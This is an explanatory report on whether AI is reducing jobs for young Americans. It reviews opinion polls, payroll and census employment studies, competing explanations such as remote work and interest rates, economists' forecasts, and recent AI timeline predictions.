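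The 24% says little about how many jobs AI has replaced, because many respondents can know about a single loss. If a share q of people have lost a job to AI, and everyone would hear about it from k friends and relatives, then the share who know at least one such person is roughly:

share = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 3%, the share reaches 24% when k is only 9. If people would hear about losses among 50 acquaintances, q would need to be just 0.5%. The formula shows how widely the true rate could vary, but it assumes that losses are spread evenly, when a layoff at one company may affect a whole group of friends.

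Respondents may also blame AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway, since employers don't always give a reason. Talev notes that research suggests the real share of job losses from AI is smaller. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, said of AI that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". Still, a young person who believes a friend lost a job to AI has a reason to expect fewer jobs, even if that belief is wrong.

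In the same poll, 78% said it would be difficult to find a job if they were looking for one, and 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year before. The 71% includes people who were uncomfortable in 2025 and still are, so it does not necessarily contradict the rising concern that Pew found.

### How much the wording matters

Marist gave people only two choices, and 67% of adults said AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, while 33% said it would create more. Three months earlier, Quinnipiac had found 56% expecting fewer job opportunities and 13% expecting more, with 31% in between or without an opinion. The pessimistic share was therefore 11 points higher in Marist's poll, and the optimistic share was 20 points higher. If opinion was the same in both polls, about two-thirds of Quinnipiac's middle group would have chosen the optimistic answer when they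 had to pick a side.

In Marist's survey, Baby Boomers and older people were the most pessimistic, at 74%, compared with 70% of Gen Z and 54% of Millennials. In Pew's and Quinnipiac's 2026 surveys, the oldest people were the least pessimistic. Because the polls disagree, a ranking of generations from any single one deserves little trust.

Questions about general concern vary even more. About a week after Quinnipiac found 80% of adults very or somewhat concerned about AI, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select all the feelings that applied from a list. Only 47% chose "concerned", while 54% chose "cautious". A mildly uneasy person counts as "somewhat concerned" on a scale but may choose a milder word from a list. Pew's 52% is different again, because it excludes the 37% who were equally concerned and excited.

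In every survey that offered both answers, more young people expected AI to take away jobs or opportunities than to add them. The ratio ranged from a little over 2 to 1 in Marist's forced-choice question to 20 to 1 in Quinnipiac's March poll, and was 3 to 1 in Harvard's question about "you". Pew and Quinnipiac repeated their jobs questions, and both found that young people's pessimism had risen by more than chance can explain. More than two-thirds of young people expect fewer jobs when the question is about the country, but the share is clearly lower when it is about their own lives.

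### A check from Europe

A European Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026 found that fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). The article says the pattern is the same in America, but it gives no percentages by age and doesn't say whether people feared for their own jobs or for jobs in general.

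The result for education differs from American findings. In the Harvard poll, young graduates were more pessimistic than young people without degrees, and Quinnipiac found a small difference in the same direction among adults of all ages. If the European question was about people's own jobs, the age pattern differs too, since Gen Z workers in the Quinnipiac poll were no more worried about their own jobs than older workers were. European students also reported saving nine hours a month with AI, more than any other group, so young people there also combine fear of AI with heavy use of it.

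## What employment records show about young workers

By late 2026 young Americans were having more trouble finding work than a few years earlier. For decades, American workers as a whole were about 30% more likely to be unemployed than recent graduates. But recent graduates are now about a third more likely to be unemployed than workers as a whole, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, which uses figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

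SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points. Unemployment rose less among all graduates under 29, from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% in the years since 2022 (Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*). Most of that group already have jobs, and people with jobs have mostly kept them.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment rose over three years for both young graduates and young workers without a degree. Those without a degree are much less likely to have jobs that AI can affect, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause of the increase.

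Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked whether the job market for recent graduates suddenly worsened in summer 2026, when that year's graduates entered it. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August than in other months, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change that conclusion.

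That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline, because the comparison years were 2022 to 2025 and a decline that began in 2023 would already have affected most of them. The CPS also surveys relatively few recent graduates each month, so a modest rise could go unnoticed.

### How economists measure exposure to AI

To separate AI from everything else that affects hiring, most researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, which is how far AI could do or change the tasks in a job. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2024) produced the most widely used ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a government database of the tasks in each occupation, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if a chatbot could do this alone, and half if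 it would need extra software:

exposure = share of tasks exposed to a chatbot alone + 0.5 × share exposed with extra software

A job with ten equally important tasks, four in the first category and two in the second, scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Software developers and customer service agents score high, and construction workers score low.

A high score doesn't mean a job is about to disappear. If accountants can work twice as fast, firms might employ fewer of them, or accounting might become cheaper and attract more customers. The ratings date from the time of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and AI can do much more now.

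Another measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, uses records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to do. It separates conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which the person works through the task with Claude's help. This comes closer to distinguishing between replacing workers and assisting them, although the index covers only Claude users.

### The Stanford payroll study

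The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. The three Stanford economists use records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month.

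They match each job title to an occupation, sort the occupations into fifths by the Eloundou ratings, and count the workers in each fifth by age. They then compare each count with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have gone from 100 workers to 110 instead of 89:

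shortfall = 1 − 89 / 110 = 19%

Nearly half of the 19% gap, the study's headline result, comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that employment fell by 19%. The two most exposed fifths had 57% of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so the losses there and the gains elsewhere almost cancelled out. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%, while employment at ages 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

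The study's main check is a comparison with older workers. If exposed occupations were simply declining, employment among experienced workers in them should have lagged too, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap. There was also no sign of mass job loss, since employment across all ages grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap came from hiring, which since 2022 has slowed more for young people in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This matches the earlier example of employers who shrink by not replacing people who leave.

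The type of AI use also seems to matter. Employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 10%, relative to other occupations, for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's use of AI to automate tasks. Use that assists people showed no such link. This is some of the study's better evidence that AI caused the decline, because it's hard to see why high interest rates, for example, would reduce employment only in occupations where AI automates tasks.

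The 19% overstates the damage to the extent that young people have taken jobs in the comparison group instead of exposed jobs, because each switch shrinks one group and enlarges the other. Suppose each group has 100 young workers, and five people who would have become junior analysts take warehouse jobs instead. The groups now have 95 and 105 workers, and the shortfall is 1 − 95 / 105, or 9.5%, even though the exposed jobs lost only 5% of their young workers and nobody is out of work.

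### Removing shocks to individual firms

Exposed jobs might also be common at firms that had a bad few years for other reasons. To deal with this, the Stanford team compared exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. Their model has three parts:

log of expected young workers = a(firm, exposure fifth) + b(firm, month) + c(exposure fifth, month)

The first term accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs. The second accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. The remaining term, c, measures the change in exposed jobs relative to other jobs in the same firm. If a bank has 10% fewer young branch staff and 15% fewer young analysts, the second term removes the shared 10%, leaving a gap of 1 − 0.85 / 0.90, or about 6%.

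In the latest data, this method gives a relative fall of about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% in the next fifth. Both are statistically significant, but the first depends heavily on which firms are in the sample. The August 2025 version used stricter rules about firm size and found a fall of 11% in the most exposed fifth. Applying the same rules to the new data gives a fall of 5%, which chance could easily explain. The result for the next fifth held up. If AI is the cause, it is a little odd that the second most exposed group shows the larger and more consistent effect, although the exposure ratings are rough.

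This history matters for reading news reports because the headline figures are not directly comparable. Earlier versions led with figures adjusted for firm shocks, first 13% and then 16%, while the new 19% is unadjusted. The unadjusted shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, when the adjusted figure was 13%. About 2 of the 6 points between 13% and 19% come from the change of measure, and the other 4 come from the gap widening by June 2026. *No Widespread Displacement*, the summary of the revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), acknowledges that the less stable adjusted results raise "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused and whether it holds outside their sample.

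### Education, timing and the ADP sample

Critics have raised three main objections to the study, and its authors tested each one. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. The estimates control for various characteristics of the occupations, and standard errors are in brackets.

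| Controlling for | Firms followed since 2018 (points) | Firms followed since 2021 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Education makes by far the biggest difference to the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts it by half or more, and the rest is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as schooling lost to the pandemic, which would weaken employment in exposed jobs because graduates do them.

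The researchers reply that controlling for education could remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. They treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. That is reasonable, but the range runs from about 6 to 19 points, and the lower end can't be told apart from zero.

Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the more exposed ones also lost young workers while the less exposed ones gained them, so education can't explain the whole pattern. Dominski and Lee found something similar in national survey data in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated to 2026). They ranked occupations by how much their exposure had grown as AI improved. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the top quarter of occupations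 and rose by 3% in the bottom quarter. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the fall in the top quarter was about 15%.

The second objection is that AI-exposed jobs began to decline before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. The ADP records also show an early decline. During the pandemic, exposed jobs did unusually well for young workers, since people could do many of them from home. Their lead over the least exposed jobs grew by about 13 points by mid-2020, then began to shrink.

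Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the lead was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. If the pandemic boom were simply unwinding, the decline should have stopped there, but the lead kept falling for more than three years, by about another 17 points. This is a good answer to the pandemic explanation, but it doesn't rule out another lasting change that began around the same time, such as remote work.

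The third objection is that ADP's clients aren't typical. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The authors compared it with the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger government survey than the CPS, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the ACS. The 95% range for the ACS estimate ran from −5.5 to +1.1 points.

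Most of the difference between ADP and the ACS comes from education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs lost 7 points relative to others in ADP but gained 25 in the ACS. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps were nearly identical, at 23 points in ADP and 21 in the ACS. The Census Bureau also changed its population estimates in 2024, which affects comparisons over time. Without the survey weights, the overall ACS gap is 5 points.

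The decline in young people's office jobs at private firms therefore looks real and probably isn't a quirk of ADP's data. But schools, hospitals and public bodies may have hired many of the young people those firms didn't, which a figure from ADP alone would not show. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the CPS, found later results compatible in size with the payroll figure, though the definitions and dates differ.

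### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners?

Exposure ratings describe what AI could do in a job, not whether an employer uses it. Two large studies compare employers that have adopted AI with those that haven't and reach opposite conclusions.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) of Harvard used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

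From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It began falling at adopters in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower relative to other firms after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar break. Adopters hired fewer juniors but didn't lose more of the ones they had. The May 2026 version also aligns firms by the date of their first AI advertisement and finds an 8% fall in junior employment two years later.

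A 9% fall at firms with 16% of the jobs would remove about 1.4% of junior jobs overall, if juniors are spread evenly across firms and junior employment at other firms did not change. That is far too little to produce the gap in the ADP records. The true effect could be larger, because many firms use AI without advertising for someone to install it.

The decline also began within months of ChatGPT's release, too soon for many companies to have replaced junior staff with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected to automate later, which would fit the experiment in which managers lowered their staffing plans after watching a video about AI. If so, some of the decline might reverse where firms expected too much of AI. An unrelated change at large, technically ambitious firms could produce the same pattern, although Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign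 that interest rates affected junior staff differently at firms that adopted AI.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and law. The researchers asked them whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

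Researchers using Danish employment records found no effect on chatbot users' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, as in America, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did. Hiring, departures and the number of young employees showed no difference between the two groups of workplaces.

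This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. Denmark's records cover every job, and asking workers about their employer's policy measures adoption more directly than searching job advertisements. But the records end in December 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks by itself. Comparing workplaces also can't detect an effect that hits all of them, such as every firm becoming cautious about hiring beginners, or clients using AI for work they used to pay an agency to do.

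The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. The International Business Times' *Many Young People Think AI Is Taking Their Jobs* (2026) reports in a summary line that American businesses increased employment by 10% in the years after adopting AI. That figure doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be quicker to buy new software.

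### What official hiring records add

In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, used government records that link workers to employers, rather than relying on one payroll company. The records don't include occupations, so Tucker ranked industries within each state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries.

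The cause was again a drop in hiring, which began immediately. The hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025, but only because it was measured against fewer jobs. If a firm with 100 young workers cuts hiring from 30 a year to 24, its hiring rate drops from 30% to 24%. Once the firm has only 80 young workers, the same 24 hires bring the rate back to 30%, even though hiring hasn't increased.

Tucker also found signs that the trend for young workers had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The official records support the ADP pattern nationally, but they have the same main weakness, which is that the change may have begun before generative AI was widely used.

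Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues of unemployment claims in California, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

### The economy as a whole

None of this shows up clearly in national totals. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from September and October (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because 178,000 people left the labor force.

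Economists disagreed about what this meant. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work already had it. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), economist Dean Baker points out that with almost no net immigration, recent growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Job growth for the year averaged 71,000 a month.

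AI doesn't appear to have caused the November job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, while finance, which is much more exposed to AI, lost 5,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, partly because of investment in AI.

SIEPR found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to the International Business Times. If AI were driving the overall rise, unemployment should have risen clearly more among the most exposed workers.

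Yale University's Budget Lab tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Its index is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the mix of an earlier date. If office clerks go from 10% to 8% of all workers and nurses from 5% to 7%, the index is 2%. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel and colleagues found no discernible disruption. The mix was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and the faster change began before ChatGPT. But the pattern in the ADP records would barely change the index, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of workers in those records and most of them have found jobs of some kind.

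The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US offer a gloomier estimate. They calculated that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as one possible cause.

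The 700,000 is a count of actual jobs, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Starting in April 2023 also makes the decline look worse, because that was soon after a hiring boom. Still, a long fall in white-collar employment while other jobs grow is unusual outside a recession, and it fits the slow hiring of young people into office work.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

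Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may so far have added more jobs in construction than companies say they have cut because of it.

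The 208,000 figure is weak evidence in either direction because companies choose how to explain their layoffs, and nobody checks whether software took over the work. "We are becoming more efficient with AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down". A company can also say this when it is cutting staff to pay for AI equipment rather than replacing them with AI.

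The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, called AI a convenient scapegoat and argued that before December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in the question too. Other employers may instead avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

Even if companies reported layoffs honestly, a count of them would miss the reduced hiring that the payroll and résumé studies mainly found, because a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

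### Other explanations for weak hiring

Several other changes could have hurt young workers at about the same time. Each of them predicts something that AI doesn't.

| Explanation | What it predicts that AI does not |
| --- | --- |
| Higher interest rates | Weak hiring at all ages in industries that depend on borrowing, and a recovery once rates fall |
| Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 | A slump mainly in technology, ending when employment is back on its earlier path |
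| More graduates | More young people in graduate jobs, but at lower pay and with more left over |
| Remote work | Fewer beginners in jobs people can do from home, whether or not AI can do them, starting in 2021 or 2022 |
| Low hiring in general | Trouble for all new entrants, including in jobs AI hardly affects |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk (2026) describes a popular chart in which stock prices rise by more than 70% from November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30%. AI is the suspected cause, but higher rates could also have reduced openings. Higher rates don't explain the gap among young workers well, because the industries most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could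 account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. The Stanford test may miss how hard the 2022 increases hit software firms, because its measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

Technology companies expanded rapidly during the pandemic and then cut back. This over-hiring probably explains some of the first year's fall but little of what followed, because the gap in the ADP records is nearly the same without technology firms or computer occupations, and it widened well past the old baseline.

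The advantage of having a degree was shrinking long before generative AI. Employ America, a research group, traces the decline to the 2010s. The gap between the employment rates of recent graduates and all workers narrowed by 0.6 points between summer 2021 and ChatGPT's release, and by another point in the year after it. A growing supply of graduates could explain rising unemployment among them, but it should also have increased the number of young people in graduate jobs, because employers could hire them for less. In the ADP records, the number of young people in those jobs fell, and base pay hardly changed relative to other jobs. Pay can be slow to adjust, and the records leave out bonuses, but the fall in employment suggests weaker demand.

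Remote work is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation. Beginners learn by working next to experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. A New York Fed analysis from June 2026, quoted by IntuitionLabs, attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the analysis also found that AI didn't explain the rise. In the same article, the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

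Data from job advertisements support Deming's account. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found that junior vacancies in exposed occupations fell much more than senior ones, but the gap opened in 2021–22 and did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. Remote work accounted for the difference. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and unemployment in summer 2026.

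Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method of another 2026 study, by Lambert and Schindler, to the ADP records and got the opposite result. Lambert and Schindler had found in résumé data that remote work explained away the effect of AI, but in the ADP data the effect of remote work disappeared. By 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure went with a fall of 1.5 points in the junior share of new hires since 2019, even after allowing for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Nobody has yet shown which result is right. Most jobs that AI can do are also jobs people can do remotely, so there are few occupations in which to test the two separately.

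Employers have been keeping their staff and hiring little, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points to weak summer hiring of teenagers, in work that AI barely affects. The Economic Policy Institute also names the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Low hiring explains why young people in general are doing badly, but it explains less well why those in jobs exposed to AI do worse than others their age. It may still account for some of that gap, because graduates start work later and may depend especially on openings at 22.

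The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, by Rodgers and Kassens, tested several of these causes together, along with shrinking manufacturing and a smaller foreign-born population. The two economists linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, Higher Ed Dive reported. That share is based on demand for workers with those skills, so it doesn't estimate how many people AI has replaced. They think AI is raising the requirements for a first job.

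These shares can't be added up, because they cover different ages and outcomes. But AI probably accounts for a minority of the overall worsening since 2022, because unemployment has risen about as much among workers with little exposure to AI as among those with a lot, and young people without degrees have been affected too. AI could account for much more of the weak hiring of beginners for exposed office jobs. The gap there is still growing, years after the pandemic boom ended and interest rates peaked, and remote work is the main alternative explanation that researchers haven't ruled out.

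## What economists and AI researchers forecast for jobs

Pew Research Center ran paired surveys of the American public and AI experts between August and October 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years. The surveys predate the advances of 2026.

Pew drew its experts from people who had written or presented work at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 1,013 of those living in the United States answered. This is a sensible way to find people who know what AI can do, but few of them study labor markets, and many make their living from AI. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 17% of the public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that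 male experts were more optimistic than female experts.

### A panel that gave numbers

Pew asked whether there would be fewer jobs, but not how many fewer. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for numerical forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

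Their main measure was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. Respondents forecast the rate overall and then under three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

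| Median forecast of participation | 2030, overall (%) | 2030, rapid AI (%) | 2050, overall (%) | 2050, rapid AI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 61.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| AI experts | 61.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 62.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| General public | 62.0 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 57.7 |

Much of the expected decline comes from an aging population. For 2030, the median economist forecast 61.5% in the slow scenario, half a point above the overall forecast. Among roughly 270 million adults, that difference is about 1.4 million people, a rough estimate of how much economists expected AI to reduce the workforce by then. An economist with that view could answer "decrease" to Quinnipiac's job-opportunities question.

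In this panel, the public was slightly more optimistic than the economists. Many of the 70% who told Quinnipiac they expected fewer job opportunities may therefore expect only a small drop. However, members of an online panel who are willing to complete a long forecasting survey aren't typical of the country.

The participation rate is also a poor measure of what young people fear. A graduate who spends a year applying for jobs without success still counts as part of the labor force, so a slump in entry-level hiring could leave the rate almost unchanged.

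Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. They expected labor force participation, which was 62% in February 2026, to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 in that scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. It comes to about 11 million people at today's population, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

The medians are very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' 2050 forecasts for the rapid scenario, the middle 80% of the distribution for labor force participation ran from about 45% to 65%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. At the high end, more people would be working or looking for work than today. The experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive.

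Economists were most confident of job growth in personal care, personal services and health, and most expected fewer clerks and assembly workers. But the occupations they expected to shrink were not generally the ones highly exposed to AI. They expected white-collar workers to increase slightly as a share of the labor force, from 20.4% in 2025 to 22% in 2050, or to stay near 20% or 21% if AI advanced rapidly. Superforecasters expected the share to fall to 16% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

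Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited, about 3%, completed the survey. The researchers had hoped to include a group of very prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two from that group took part. The forecasts also predate most of the advances of 2026.

### When cheaper work means more jobs

Some economists, including Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expect AI to create jobs as well as remove them. One reason to expect this is that AI makes work cheaper, which attracts more customers, and businesses need people to serve them. Economic theory doesn't settle whether this is enough to keep employment up. Karger and colleagues note that in standard models, rapid technological change can raise or lower employment in the short run and has no effect on it in the long run.

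Suppose 100 web designers each build 10 sites a year, and AI then lets each build 20. The same 1,000 sites would need only 50 designers. But if designers' pay is the whole cost of a site, and competition forces firms to pass on the savings, the price halves and customers buy more. If sales rise to 1,500 sites, there is work for 75 designers. At 2,000 sites, all 100 keep their jobs, and at 3,000 sites, firms need 150 designers.

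Economists measure customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is e, the new price is a fraction r of the old one, and each worker produces g times as much, then:

employment = 100 × r^(−e) / g

The price falls less when a site has costs that AI doesn't reduce, such as hosting and advertising. If pay is half the cost, doubling each designer's output cuts the price by a quarter instead of half.

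| Elasticity of demand | Designers needed if pay is the whole cost | Designers needed if pay is half the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 77 |
| 2.5 | 283 | 103 |

Employment holds up if the price elasticity of demand is at least 1 when pay is the whole cost, or at least about 2.4 when pay is half the cost. Demand might respond that strongly for things many people have gone without, such as websites for small shops that couldn't afford them. It is unlikely to for tax returns, because hardly anyone needs more than one.

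Even where jobs disappear, the money customers save can create work elsewhere. In the top row of the table, where designers' pay is the whole cost of a website, customers spend 29% less on websites. If they spend the savings on other services whose workers earn the same as designers, that pays for 29 jobs, as many as web design lost. This is roughly why simple models predict no lasting loss of employment. But the new jobs may be in nursing homes or restaurants, and the 29 designers may not want them or be qualified for them.

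Beginners could struggle to get hired even when the occupation grows. If AI does the simple tasks that firms used to give juniors, extra customers might create more work for experienced designers but no openings for new ones.

The example also assumes that every site still needs a designer. As long as that is true, automating some of the designer's tasks can make the rest more valuable, because a designer who no longer writes code has more time for clients. But if AI can build the whole site on its own, sales can triple without any new hiring.

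### How soon AI might do all white-collar work

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026 by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasting group is best known for its "AI 2027" scenario.

Lifland and colleagues start their reasoning from a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, done by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their models.

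They then extended recent trends in several ways. In most of the simple projections, AI becomes good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. After that, AI would improve itself even faster, until it outperformed top human experts at virtually everything. The group assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

Outsiders can't fully check the main evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change their main conclusions.

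In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published days after the Quinnipiac results, group member Daniel Kokotajlo forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also brought his forecast forward. He had thought superintelligence was probably the better part of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

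Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040. Erdil debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better without more computer chips or new real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of such runaway improvement in the next three years at 10–20%, because the evidence for it is thin, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

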